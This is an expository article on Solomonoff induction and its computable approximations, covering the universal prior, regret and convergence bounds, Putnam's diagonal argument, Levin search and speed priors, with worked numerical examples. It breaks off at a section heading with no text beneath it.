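# Solomonoff induction and its computable approximations, from program search to neural networks

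## What is Solomonoff induction, and what does it guarantee?

Solomonoff induction is a method for predicting how a sequence will continue. It averages the predictions of every program that could have produced the sequence so far, giving a program of length $L$ bits weight $2^{-L}$, so short programs count for far more than long ones. This combines two old rules of thumb, keeping every explanation that fits the facts and preferring the simple ones. No computer can carry out the method in full, but its accuracy has an unusually broad mathematical guarantee, which makes it a natural ideal for judging practical predictors.

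Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher, outlined the method in a 1960 report and developed it in a two-part paper in 1964. In *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, he describes the first part as presenting four models of induction with few rigorous results, and the second as testing them on three problems. For one of these, a biased coin, the method gave Laplace's rule of succession: after $s$ heads in $n$ tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is $(s+1)/(n+2)$. The mathematician Leonid Levin made the definitions rigorous around 1970, and Solomonoff published the main guarantee in 1978.

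### Prediction and code length

Solomonoff induction predicts sequences of bits. The bits arrive one at a time, and before each one the predictor assigns a probability to 0 and a probability to 1. Text, pictures and measurements can all be encoded as bits, and Solomonoff thought that almost any problem of induction could be put in this form.

The usual score for such a predictor is log loss, $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the predictor gave to the bit that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, a quarter gives 2, and 0.99 gives about 0.014. Confident mistakes produce large losses, and the loss is infinite if the predictor gave probability zero to something that happens. Because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, the losses over a sequence $x$ add up to $-\log_2 p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the probability that the predictor in effect gave to the entire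 sequence.

A predictor's log loss on a sequence is also about the number of bits needed to store that sequence with arithmetic coding. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to the predictor's two probabilities for the first bit. It keeps the part for the bit that occurred, divides that part for the second bit, and so on. The final interval has width $p(x)$, and a binary fraction of about $-\log_2 p(x)$ digits identifies it. A decoder that runs the same predictor can repeat the divisions and recover the sequence. For example, if a predictor gives probability 0.9 to each bit that occurs, a thousand bits compress to about 152. Prediction under log loss and compression can therefore be discussed interchangeably.

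### The universal prior

Take a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and call it the reference machine. It reads its program bit by bit from one tape and writes output on another, never taking back what it has written. Now feed it coin flips instead of a program. The universal prior $M(x)$ is the probability that the output begins with $x$. Any particular program of $L$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-L}$, so

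$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where $U$ is the reference machine, $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$, and $x*$ stands for any output that starts with $x$. To avoid counting a program again with useless bits tacked on the end, Solomonoff, in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, admits a program to the sum only if dropping its last bit would spoil the match.

The predicted probability that a 1 follows $x$ is $M(x1)/M(x)$. Some programs print $x$ and then run forever without printing anything more, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 can total less than one. $M$ is therefore a semimeasure, not a true probability distribution.

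Suppose that only two programs fit the data so far, one of 10 bits and one of 13, and that they disagree about the next bit. Their weights are $1/1024$ and $1/8192$, so the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of the shorter program, and the bit it predicts gets probability $8/9$. The loss is 0.17 bits if that bit comes and 3.17 bits if the other one does, in which case the 10-bit program is eliminated. Because the programs are deterministic, data can only eliminate them. The odds between any two programs of these lengths that still fit the data stay at 8 to 1 however long the sequence grows, since they depend only on the lengths.

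In the real mixture, infinitely many programs fit any data. Some contain the whole sequence verbatim and then continue arbitrarily, but these programs are long, so each has little weight.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the reference machine

The length of the shortest program that produces an object is its Kolmogorov complexity:

$$K(x)=\min_p\{\ell(p):U(p)=x\}.$$

Kolmogorov complexity is named after Andrey Kolmogorov, who arrived at the idea independently of Solomonoff, as did Gregory Chaitin. A million alternating zeros and ones have a low complexity, and so do the first million binary digits of π, which look patternless but can be generated by a short program. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because there are too few short programs to generate most sequences of that length. Fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs are shorter than $n-10$ bits, so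 fewer than one in 1,024 $n$-bit strings can be compressed by more than 10 bits.

All of this depends on the machine, since a task that takes 10 bits in one programming language may take 300 in another. The invariance theorem limits the dependence. For any two universal machines $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $c$ such that, for every $x$,

$$|K_U(x)-K_V(x)|\le c.$$

The proof uses an interpreter for $U$'s language that runs on machine $V$. Prepending this interpreter to any program for $U$ turns it into an equivalent program for $V$, and the interpreter's length does not depend on $x$. The same argument works with $U$ and $V$ swapped, and it also shows that the universal priors of the two machines differ by at most a constant factor.

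For two fixed machines, the difference in complexity per bit shrinks to zero as the sequence grows. But Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that for a given sequence the difference in complexity can be arbitrarily large, because one can always choose a machine with that sequence built in. A 10,000-bit interpreter is negligible in length compared with a gigabyte of data, but it is 100 times as long as a 100-bit sequence. The theorem also does not guarantee that two machines will make similar predictions, and researchers still dispute how much the choice of machine matters.

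### The same prior as a mixture of sources

The programs in the example each printed one fixed sequence, but much real data involves chance. The universal prior can handle such data because a program may keep reading coin flips and use them to generate its output. To imitate a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time, a program can treat the incoming flips as a compressed file and run an arithmetic decoder on them, which gives a random sequence with the right bias.

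Let $\mu$ be a source, that is, a rule that gives a probability to every sequence, and let $K(\mu)$ be the length of the shortest program that turns coin flips into samples from it. Random input begins with that program with probability $2^{-K(\mu)}$. When it does, the output begins with $x$ with probability $\mu(x)$. There are other ways to get $x$, so

$$M(x)\ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x).$$

This inequality goes by the name of dominance, and every guarantee below rests on it. It also suggests a second definition of the universal prior, as a Bayesian mixture, which is a predictor that averages many hypotheses according to their prior weight and their success so far:

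$$\xi(x)=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\nu(x).$$

The sum runs over all computable sources $\nu$ and, strictly, also over semimeasures that a program can only approximate from below. *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2000) notes that this mixture agrees with the coin-flip prior up to a constant factor. Sterkenburg sharpens this by showing that every coin-flip prior for some universal machine is exactly a mixture for some computable choice of weights, and that the reverse also holds. So we can think of Solomonoff induction either as running random programs or as Bayesian updating over all these sources.

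### The regret bound

Regret is the total log loss of one predictor minus that of another on the same data. For a Bayesian mixture there is a very simple limit on it. Let $\xi$ be any mixture, computable or not, in which source $\mu$ has prior weight $w$. The mixture is a sum of nonnegative terms and $w\,\mu(x)$ is one of them, so $\xi(x)\ge w\,\mu(x)$. Taking logarithms,

$$-\log_2\xi(x)-\big(-\log_2\mu(x)\big)\le-\log_2 w.$$

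The left side is the regret of the mixture against $\mu$. A member with a prior weight of $1/1024$ can therefore beat the mixture by at most 10 bits in total, however long the sequence is. The bound holds for every individual sequence, including one that an adversary chose to make the mixture predict badly, whether or not $\mu$ or any other member generated the data.

The universal prior gives $\mu$ weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so the regret is at most $K(\mu)$ bits. A sender who knew the best source could compress the data by transmitting the source's program, followed by the data encoded using that program. Encoding the data with the universal prior takes no more bits than this and doesn't require knowing which source is best.

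In the two-program example, the mixture had given the data a probability of $9/8192$ before the disputed bit, a total loss of 9.83 bits. If the 13-bit program is right about that bit, the mixture loses another 3.17 bits, bringing the total to exactly 13. Including other programs in the mixture could only lower this total.

The same accounting limits the number of wrong predictions. Suppose the predictor always guesses the bit it considers more likely. Whenever it is wrong, it had given the actual bit a probability of at most one half, so its log loss on that bit was at least 1 bit. If a program of $N$ bits produces the sequence, total log loss is at most $N$, so the predictor makes at most $N$ errors. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a fluid simulation or a film generator that fits in $N$ bits. The predictor makes fewer than $N$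 errors and then gets every further bit right. A film may run to billions of bits, so if the program that generates it is short, the predictor gets only a tiny fraction of them wrong.

Any positive weights would give some finite bound, not only weights that favor short programs. Sterkenburg argues on this ground that the guarantee comes from dominance and that it is unclear what Occam's razor adds. He is right about eventual success, but the choice of weights also affects the size of the bound. The weights can total no more than one, so most sources must get very little, and weighting by $2^{-K}$ gives more to simple sources. The bound is therefore only a few bits for simple sources but many bits for complex ones. Whether this is a good trade-off depends on whether the sources one meets are simple on the chosen machine, which mathematics alone cannot settle.

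### Solomonoff's convergence theorem

Low regret means low total loss. Solomonoff's theorem of 1978 concerns something more direct, namely whether the predicted probabilities come close to the true ones. Suppose that a computable source $\mu$ generates the data. Then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\big(M(1\mid x_{<t})-\mu(1\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big]\le\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu).$$

Here $x_{<t}$ means the bits before time $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_\mu$ is an average over the sequences that the source might produce. The sum on the left has infinitely many terms and the right side is a fixed number, so the expected error must approach zero.

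The theorem follows from the regret bound in two steps. The first is to average the regret over the sequences that $\mu$ generates. This average is the relative entropy between $\mu$ and $M$, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, summed over all time steps. It is at most $K(\mu)$ bits, or $K(\mu)\ln 2$ in natural-log units. The second step uses the known inequality that if the true probability of a 1 is $y$ and the predicted probability is $z$, then $2(y-z)^2$ is at most the relative entropy at that time step. Summing over all time steps and dividing by two gives the theorem.

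Texts give different constants because they count the squared error differently. Solomonoff's constant is one half of $\ln 2$ because he counts only the error in the probability of a 1. Hutter, in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences*, extends the theorem to any finite alphabet and counts the error in the probability of every symbol. With two symbols, an error of 0.1 in the probability of a 1 is also an error of 0.1 in the probability of a 0, so the sum doubles and the constant becomes $\ln 2$.

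For a source with a complexity of 1,000 bits, the total expected squared error is at most about 347. A prediction that misses the true probability by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the total, so on average there are at most about 34,700 such misses, even if the sequence never ends.

Hutter also bounds the number of wrong guesses when the source is random. This takes a separate proof because two predictors with nearly equal probabilities can still guess differently, if one puts a symbol just below one half and the other just above. Let $E$ be the expected number of errors for a predictor that knows $\mu$. The universal predictor's expected number of errors exceeds $E$ by at most $2H+2\sqrt{EH}$, where $H$ is no greater than $K(\mu)\ln 2$. With a complexity of 100 bits and 10,000 unavoidable errors, the excess is at most about 1,800, or 18 per cent. With a million unavoidable errors, it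 is at most about 16,800, or under 2 per cent. The excess may keep growing as $E$ grows, but its share of the total errors tends to zero.

### What the guarantee assumes and leaves open

The convergence theorem assumes that the source is computable, meaning that some program can calculate its probabilities. It does not require the observations to be independent, the source to stay the same over time, or the data to revisit earlier situations, all of which are common assumptions in statistics. Sterkenburg remarks that it is hard to evaluate whether nature as a whole is computable. If the source is not computable, Solomonoff induction may not converge to it, but the regret bound still guarantees that Solomonoff induction loses at most $K$ bits to any computable predictor.

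The theorem does not determine when the errors will occur, and they can come in rare bursts after long stretches of accurate prediction. Solomonoff infers that the errors in individual bits must shrink faster than $1/n$, where $n$ is the length of the data, but the bound does not imply this. Suppose the squared error is $1/k^2$ at position $2^k$, for each positive integer $k$, and zero everywhere else. The total is finite, about 1.6, but the squared error at bit $2^{20}$, roughly the millionth, is $1/400$, which is thousands of times larger than $1/n$.

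His own example shows how this might happen. A system answers questions about algebra until its errors are tiny, and then the questions turn to linguistics. The system makes new errors, but they don't violate the error bound, because a source that covers both subjects has a longer description than one that covers only algebra, and the larger $K$ allows more total error. Somebody who had seen only the algebra questions could not have known that the larger bound applied, so a long run of good predictions does not show that the errors are over.

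The practical value of the guarantee depends on the size of $K$. The regret bound is almost useless for a sequence shorter than $K$ bits, because a predictor that always answers one half loses exactly $n$ bits on $n$ bits of data, which is less than the $K$ bits of regret the bound allows. Solomonoff accepts that $K$ is normally unknown, and he proposes reducing it by building useful concepts into the reference machine. Programs for likely sources then need fewer bits, and the mixture has less to learn from the data.

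## Why can no program carry it out?

Computing $M(x)$ exactly would require knowing which programs print $x$. If a program prints $x$, we can find out by running it for long enough. But a program that has printed nothing after a million steps may still print $x$ later, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine which programs will eventually finish. This is the halting problem, and it rules out the obvious way of computing $M$.

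A sum can have a simple value even when its terms are hard to find, so the difficulty of finding the terms of $M$ doesn't rule out every way of computing it. The proof that no program computes $M$ uses an argument that the American philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. The argument applies to every predictor that a computer can run, so it also limits every approximation to Solomonoff induction.

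### Lower bounds on the prior

A computer can still approximate $M(x)$. It runs the first program for one step, then the first two for two steps, and so on, so that every program eventually gets as much time as it needs. Whenever a program of $L$ bits finishes printing $x$, the computer adds $2^{-L}$ to a running total. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that this total never falls and that it converges to $M(x)$. A quantity that a program can approximate from below in this way is called lower semicomputable.

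Nobody can tell how far the total still has to rise. Suppose it stands at $9/1024$ and a 5-bit program is still running. If that program eventually prints $x$, it will add $32/1024$ and more than quadruple the total. If it never does, the total may already be almost exact.

Any true probability distribution that is lower semicomputable is also fully computable. Its values for all strings of the same length as $x$ add up to one, so rising lower bounds on the other strings' values give a falling upper bound on the value for $x$, and the upper and lower bounds on that value converge. This method fails for $M$ because $M$ is only a semimeasure. Its values can add up to less than one, and no program can work out in general how much probability is missing.

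### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam was attacking the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a formal definition of how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. According to *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018), Putnam took the aim of this project to be a "universal learning machine". He required that the machine eventually detect any pattern that a program can generate and that it be computable, then proved that nothing can meet both requirements.

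In its simplest form, the proof starts from any computable predictor and builds a sequence one bit at a time. At each step, run the predictor on the bits so far and append the bit to which it gives probability at most one half, choosing 0 if there is a tie. The procedure is a program, so the sequence is computable. Yet the predictor never gives the next bit a probability above one half, however much of the sequence it has seen. (If the predictor's probabilities are computable only to within a small error, the appended bit might get a probability of 0.51, which makes no real difference.)

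Here is the construction applied to Laplace's rule, which gives a 1 the probability $(s+1)/(n+2)$ after $s$ ones in $n$ bits:

| Bits so far | Probability of a 1 | Bit appended | Probability of that bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 | 2/5 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01010 | 3/7 | 1 | 3/7 |

The sequence alternates. Laplace's rule counts ones and ignores their order, so it can't learn even this pattern. It loses 7.1 bits on the first six bits, more than the 6 bits lost by always giving each bit probability one half. On the first thousand bits it loses about 1,005 bits.

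An obvious repair is to keep separate counts for bits that follow a 0 and bits that follow a 1. The repaired predictor soon learns the alternating sequence. But Putnam's construction then produces a new sequence, 001 followed by 0011 repeated forever, on which the repaired predictor does no better than guessing. However we repair the predictor further, it will have its own diagonal sequence as long as it is computable.

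How far a predictor falls behind the universal prior depends on how complex the predictor is. A program for the diagonal sequence needs only the predictor's program and a few extra instructions. If the predictor's program is 1,000 bits long, the universal prior loses little more than 1,000 bits on the entire sequence, while the predictor loses at least a million on the first million bits. If the predictor's program is a billion bits long, the argument guarantees a gap only on sequences longer than about a billion bits.

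Leike and Hutter use the same construction to prove that $M$ is not computable. If $M$ were computable, its predictions would be too, and we could build a computable sequence on which $M$ gives each successive bit a probability of at most one half. The probability of the first $t$ bits would then be at most $2^{-t}$. But some program generates the sequence, and if that program is 500 bits long, dominance means the probability never falls below $2^{-500}$. The two bounds contradict each other at the 501st bit.

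Solomonoff already knew of a similar limit. According to Sterkenburg, one of the models in the 1964 paper is a mixture of computable sources only, and Solomonoff remarked there that the mixture is not computable and so is not one of the sources it combines.

### Carnap's reply and Putnam's exception

Carnap denied that an inductive method must learn every computable pattern. Putnam's example was a sequence in which the prime-numbered positions are red, and Carnap answered that no physicist would take such a law seriously. He proposed to consider only laws in which the next item depends on a fixed number of items just before it. A computable method can learn all such laws. This is a reasonable way to design a predictor, but it gives up the claim to universality that Putnam had set out to refute.

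Putnam believed that ordinary scientific practice could do what Carnap's formulas could not. Scientists accept the first hypothesis proposed that fits the data and keep it until it fails. In this way they will settle on any true computable hypothesis, provided somebody proposes it. Sterkenburg, building on work by Kevin Kelly and colleagues, replies that this only moves the problem to the supply of hypotheses. No program can list all the computable hypotheses and nothing else, so a computable supply will always miss some. If an incomputable supply is allowed, a Bayesian mixture can use it too and will do just as well. Sterkenburg's reply seems right, because Putnam's method succeeds only by leaving the hardest part, proposing the hypotheses, to something outside the method.

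### Semimeasures as an attempted escape

The theory of computation has a similar diagonal argument and a well-known way around it. Suppose a program could list all the computable functions $f_1,f_2,\dots$ that return a whole number for every whole number. Then $g(n)=f_n(n)+1$ would also be such a function, but it would differ from each $f_n$ at the input $n$, so it would be missing from the list. Therefore no program can produce such a list. But if we also admit functions that run forever on some inputs, a program can list them all by listing every program. When $f_n(n)$ never returns a value, neither does $g(n)$, which removes the contradiction and makes a universal computer possible.

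Levin did the same for probabilities by considering all lower semicomputable semimeasures instead of only computable probability distributions. Each semimeasure describes the output of some machine that is fed coin flips and may eventually stop printing, so a program can list them all by listing the machines. A suitably weighted mixture of the whole list is also lower semicomputable, so it belongs to the class. $M$ is such a mixture, and it dominates every member of the class, whereas no computable distribution dominates all the computable distributions.

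Sterkenburg regards semimeasures mainly as formally necessary to reach this result. Some researchers have tried to interpret the missing probability, for example as the chance that the sequence ends. But Solomonoff's approach supposes that everything worth predicting can be encoded in the bits, so the end of the sequence could arguably be encoded there too.

### Predictions are harder than the prior

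Prediction requires the ratio $M(x1)/M(x)$, and lower bounds on the numerator and denominator do not give a lower bound on the ratio. Suppose the programs found so far give $3/1024$ for $x1$ and $4/1024$ for $x$, so the estimated probability of a 1 is 0.75. Then an 8-bit program prints $x0$, which doubles the total for $x$ and cuts the estimate to 0.375. Later a 7-bit program prints $x1$, and the estimate rises to about 0.69.

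Leike and Hutter were the first to prove that no method can produce rising lower bounds that converge to $M$'s predictions, which means the predictions are not lower semicomputable. They used a sequence in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, but $M$'s probability for the repeated bit does not converge to 1. If the predictions were lower semicomputable, one could construct a lower semicomputable semimeasure that copies $M$'s predictions on the odd-numbered bits and predicts every repetition with certainty. The ratio of its probability for the sequence to $M$'s would grow without bound, which contradicts dominance.

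Sterkenburg's later proof is shorter and relies only on the fact that $M$ converges on every computable sequence. Suppose a program can produce rising lower bounds on the predicted probabilities. We can then compute these bounds in parallel for sequences of ones of every length, until one bound shows that the probability of another 1 is above one half. This must happen eventually, because the sequence of all ones is computable and $M$ converges on it. At that point, we write a 0 instead.

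We then continue with ones and search again. The search must succeed, because the bits so far followed by ones forever also make a computable sequence. We write another 0 and repeat the process without end. The resulting sequence is computable, but it contains infinitely many zeros where the predictor gave a 1 a probability above one half. The predictor therefore does not converge on it, which contradicts Solomonoff's theorem, so the assumed lower bounds cannot exist.

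Lower bounds can show that a probability is above one half, which is all this diagonal argument requires, but they can never show that it is at most one half, as the simpler argument requires. Putnam's original 1963 argument already had this more elaborate form, so it covers the predictions of a theory that Solomonoff had not yet published in full.

### Convergence without improvement

The predictions are still limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of estimates that converges to the right value. Leike and Hutter compare such a program to an anytime algorithm, which one can stop at any moment to get a provisional answer. Unlike lower bounds, which never get worse even though their remaining error is unknown, these estimates can move away from the right value before they converge. In the example above, the estimate went from 0.75 to 0.375 to 0.69, and if the true value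 is 0.7, the second estimate was much worse than the first.

Normalising $M$ removes the missing probability but not this difficulty. Solomonoff's method divides the values for the two possible continuations by their sum, so if $M$ gives 0.6 to a 1 and 0.2 to a 0, the normalised probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. The normalised prior is at least as large as $M$ on every string, so it keeps dominance and predicts just as well. But it is a true probability distribution, and a true distribution with computable lower bounds would be computable, which the diagonal argument rules out. The normalised prior is therefore only limit-computable, as the predictions already were.

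Another way to fix the missing probability is to throw out every program that stops printing. This makes the prior harder to compute, because one would have to know that a program will print forever. Leike and Hutter construct a reference machine for which the resulting prior is not even limit-computable.

Sterkenburg shows that accepting limit-computable predictors as legitimate methods and looking for the best of them also fails. For any limit-computable predictor, one can build a limit-computable sequence on which it never converges. The same thing happens at every higher level, where the machines may consult an oracle for the halting problem or for something harder. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, find a related conflict in systems that assign probabilities to sentences of arithmetic. Several natural proposals give probabilities that no arithmetical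 formula can define, and the most natural way of weakening them makes the probabilities definable but still not computable.

### What an approximation loses

A working predictor has to answer in finite time, so it needs a rule for when to stop improving its estimate. If a program can apply that rule, for instance by stopping each candidate program after a million steps, the whole procedure is a computable predictor and therefore has a diagonal sequence. If no program can apply the rule, a computer cannot carry out the method. Sterkenburg concludes that any computable approximation loses the one property that made Solomonoff induction special.

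A computable predictor may be excellent on many sequences, but on its diagonal sequence it loses at least one bit for every bit it reads, so its total loss grows without limit while the exact method's stays finite. With more computing time, a new predictor can handle that sequence, but it fails on another. A computable approximation is therefore not universal, whereas approximating π to ten digits leaves only a small, known error.

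Computable approximations also lose the guarantee that different versions will eventually agree. On data from a computable source, exact universal priors for two different reference machines almost surely converge to the same predictions. Neth (2022) points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that two computable approximations need not converge. In an extreme example, one predictor always gives the next bit a probability of one half of being 0, and another is certain that every bit is 0. Their predictions never converge on a string of zeros, which is the first predictor's diagonal sequence.

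How much this matters in practice depends on the predictor. The diagonal sequence of a large, sophisticated predictor depends on the details of its calculations, so there is little reason to expect weather records or English prose to follow it. An adversary with a copy of the predictor could still produce it. A weak predictor can fail on quite ordinary sequences, such as the alternating bits that defeat Laplace's rule.

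The regret bound still holds for a computable mixture over a limited class of sources, because it holds for any Bayesian mixture. The design problem is to find a class that is small enough to compute with but still contains good predictors of the expected data.

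## What survives when programs are charged for running time?

A computer can answer in finite time only if something limits its work. The simplest way to adapt the universal prior is to impose fixed limits. Grau-Moya and colleagues define a truncated universal prior that counts only programs of at most $L$ bits, runs each for at most $s$ steps, and stops the output at $n$ bits:

$$M_{s,L,n}(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,\ell(p)\le L,\;U^s(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

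Here $U^s(p)$ is what program $p$ has printed after $s$ steps. Raising the limits can only add programs to the sum, and the sum eventually includes every program that contributes to $M(x)$, so the truncated prior converges to $M(x)$ from below.

The regret bound still holds within the limits: if a program of $\ell$ bits prints the data in time, the truncated prior loses at most $\ell$ bits on them. But a program that exceeds the time limit by even one step contributes nothing to the prior. With $L=40$ there are fewer than $2^{41}$ programs, so almost all of the $2^{100}$ strings of 100 bits get probability zero, and the loss on them is infinite. (Averaging the truncated prior equally with a predictor that gives each bit probability one half removes the infinite losses and adds at most one bit to any other loss.) Even with these limits, running $2^{41}$ programs for a million steps each takes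 about $2\times10^{18}$ steps.

### Running every small machine

Researchers have carried out an enumeration of this kind, using small Turing machines as the programs. A Turing machine has a fixed number of internal states and reads and writes symbols on a tape. The enumeration relies on Levin's coding theorem. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that a random program prints exactly $x$ and then halts. By this theorem, $-\log_2 m(x)$ equals the Kolmogorov complexity of $x$ to within a constant, if programs mark their own ends. A string printed by one in 1,024 random programs therefore has a complexity of 10 bits, give or take that constant.

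*Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues, 2012) estimates $m(x)$ as the share of halting machines that print $x$, an approach called the Coding Theorem Method. There are $22^{10}$, or about 26.6 trillion, machines with five states and two symbols. Symmetries and other shortcuts cut the number that had to be run to under 10 trillion. The results cover every string shorter than 12 bits and most strings of 12 to 16 bits. Ordinary compression programs don't measure the complexity of such short strings well.

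Because of the halting problem, anyone running these machines must choose when to give up on each one. Among four-state machines, the longest run that halts takes 107 steps, so a machine still running after that will never halt. One five-state machine halts only after 47,176,870 steps, which is too long to run trillions of machines. Soler-Toscano and colleagues stopped each five-state machine after 500 steps, so their table leaves out every machine that halts later.

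The method does not extend far, because six states give about 3,600 times as many machines as five. According to *Tighter Bounds for Algorithmic Complexity Estimation* (Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026), the tables still rest mainly on the five-state case. To estimate the complexity of longer strings, researchers cut them into short blocks, look up each distinct block in the table, and add the logarithm of the number of times it occurs. But if the block size stays fixed while the data grow, this estimate becomes nearly the same as one based on block frequencies alone, and it misses most of the long-range structure that a program could exploit. Sakabe and colleagues propose describing some blocks by reference to others, and show that finding the best such description is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast general method.

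It is also unclear how much the numbers depend on the type of machine. The constant in the coding theorem could easily exceed the whole complexity of a 12-bit string, so the theorem guarantees nothing at this scale. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) provides some reassuring evidence by comparing the table with description lengths on a quite different small machine. The correlation over all strings of up to 12 bits is 0.91 to 0.92, though some of that agreement comes from length alone, since longer strings tend to be more complex on any machine. The correlation was only 0.79 to 0.81 before the second machine was adjusted to treat 0 and 1 alike, so the machine's design still affects the results.

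### Levin search

In 1973 Levin described a way to divide computing time without a fixed cutoff. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a non-technical guide, introduces the idea with two algorithms. If you don't know which is faster on your problem, you can run both at half speed and stop when either one finishes. This takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone.

Levin search does the same with all programs at once, giving a program of $\ell$ bits a fraction $2^{-\ell}$ of the time. It works on problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a number, and proceeds in phases. In phase $i$:

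1. Take every program of at most $i$ bits.
2. Run each program of $\ell$ bits for $2^{i-\ell}$ steps, starting from the beginning.
3. Check any answer that comes out, and stop if it is correct.
4. Otherwise go on to phase $i+1$, which gives every program twice as long.

In phase 3, for example, a 1-bit program gets four steps, a 2-bit program two steps and a 3-bit program one. Each output must be checked because a program can print anything. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives matrix multiplication as a poor fit for the method, since checking a proposed product takes about as long as computing it.

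If some program of $\ell$ bits solves the problem in $t$ steps, including the check, Levin search needs on the order of $2^{\ell}t$ steps. The factor $2^{\ell}$ is the same for large and small instances of the problem, so Levin search is as fast as the best algorithm, whatever that is, up to a constant factor. For a 100-bit program, however, that factor is about $10^{30}$. Another method, due to Hutter, takes at most about five times as long as the fastest algorithm that provably solves the problem, plus a fixed amount of time, exponential in the proof's length, to search for the proof.

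The search becomes more practical if it can build on earlier solutions. *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a system that first spent about 0.3 days on a personal computer learning to print a number of 1s followed by equally many 2s. Within a few more days, it reused parts of that program to find a general solution to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. It solved every case up to 30 disks, the largest of which takes more than a billion moves. Much of this success came from the programming language and the order of the tasks, which made the useful programs short.

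### Adding time to length

The phase in which Levin search finds a program depends on the program's length plus the logarithm of its running time. Levin turned this sum into a measure of complexity:

$$Kt(x)=\min_p\{\ell(p)+\log_2 t(p,x)\},$$

where $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps that $p$ takes to print $x$. One extra bit of program costs as much as a doubling of the running time. This rate of exchange is natural for a search, because each extra bit doubles the number of candidates to try.

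Suppose that a 100-bit program prints $x$ in $2^{40}$ steps and a 120-bit program prints it in $2^{10}$ steps. The first scores $100+40=140$ and the second $120+10=130$. If these are the best two programs, $K(x)$ is 100, from the first program, and $Kt(x)$ is 130, from the second. Levin search would finish running the longer program ten phases before the shorter one, after about a thousandth of the work. That would still be around $10^{39}$ steps, which would take a computer performing $10^{18}$ steps a second about 43 trillion years.

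Unlike $K$, $Kt$ is computable. There is always a program that contains $x$ verbatim, and its score is only slightly more than the length of $x$. The search can therefore stop after that phase, since no program found later could score lower. In *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, first published in 1984, Levin states that an algorithm can list all strings with a given $Kt$ in time exponential in that value, and that no measure with this property is smaller by more than a constant factor.

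### Two speed priors

A speed prior charges for time in the weights of a mixture instead of picking out one best program. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist then working in Switzerland, introduced the first one in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* and gave it a paper of its own in *The Speed Prior* (2002). It uses the phases of Levin search without the checking:

$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}2^{-i}\sum_{p\to_i x}2^{-\ell(p)},$$

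where $p\to_i x$ means that $p$ prints $x$ within its allotted time in phase $i$. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before and gets half the weight.

One can also draw samples from this prior with a coin. Toss until the first head, and if that takes $i$ tosses, allow $2^i$ steps. Then run the reference machine, tossing for each program bit that it asks for and halving the remaining time whenever it asks. Each program bit therefore costs twice, once because the coin must produce the right value and once because the bit halves the time. Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that $S_{\text{Fast}}$ agrees up to a constant factor with a simpler sum in which this double charge is visible:

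$$\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-2\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}.$$

They propose a variant that charges for length only once, so that each program's weight is 2 to the power of minus its $Kt$ score:

$$S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}.$$

The difference is large enough to reverse the ranking of the two programs in the example:

| Prior | Weight of 100-bit program ($2^{40}$ steps) | Weight of 120-bit program ($2^{10}$ steps) | Larger weight |
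|---|---|---|---|
| Universal prior $M$ | $2^{-100}$ | $2^{-120}$ | 100-bit, by $2^{20}$ |
| $S_{Kt}$ | $2^{-140}$ | $2^{-130}$ | 120-bit, by $2^{10}$ |
| $S_{\text{Fast}}$ | about $2^{-240}$ | about $2^{-250}$ | 100-bit, by $2^{10}$ |

When a prior penalizes running time, a faster program eventually outweighs a shorter, slower one, because a program's length is fixed while its running time grows with the data. Suppose a 100-bit program takes $n^2$ steps to print $n$ bits, a 120-bit program takes $n$ steps, and both fit a sequence forever. Under the universal prior, the odds between them never change. Under $S_{Kt}$, the faster program overtakes the shorter one after about a million bits. Schmidhuber's $S_{\text{Fast}}$, despite its name, favors the slower program for longer, until about a trillion bits.

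### What the speed priors can predict

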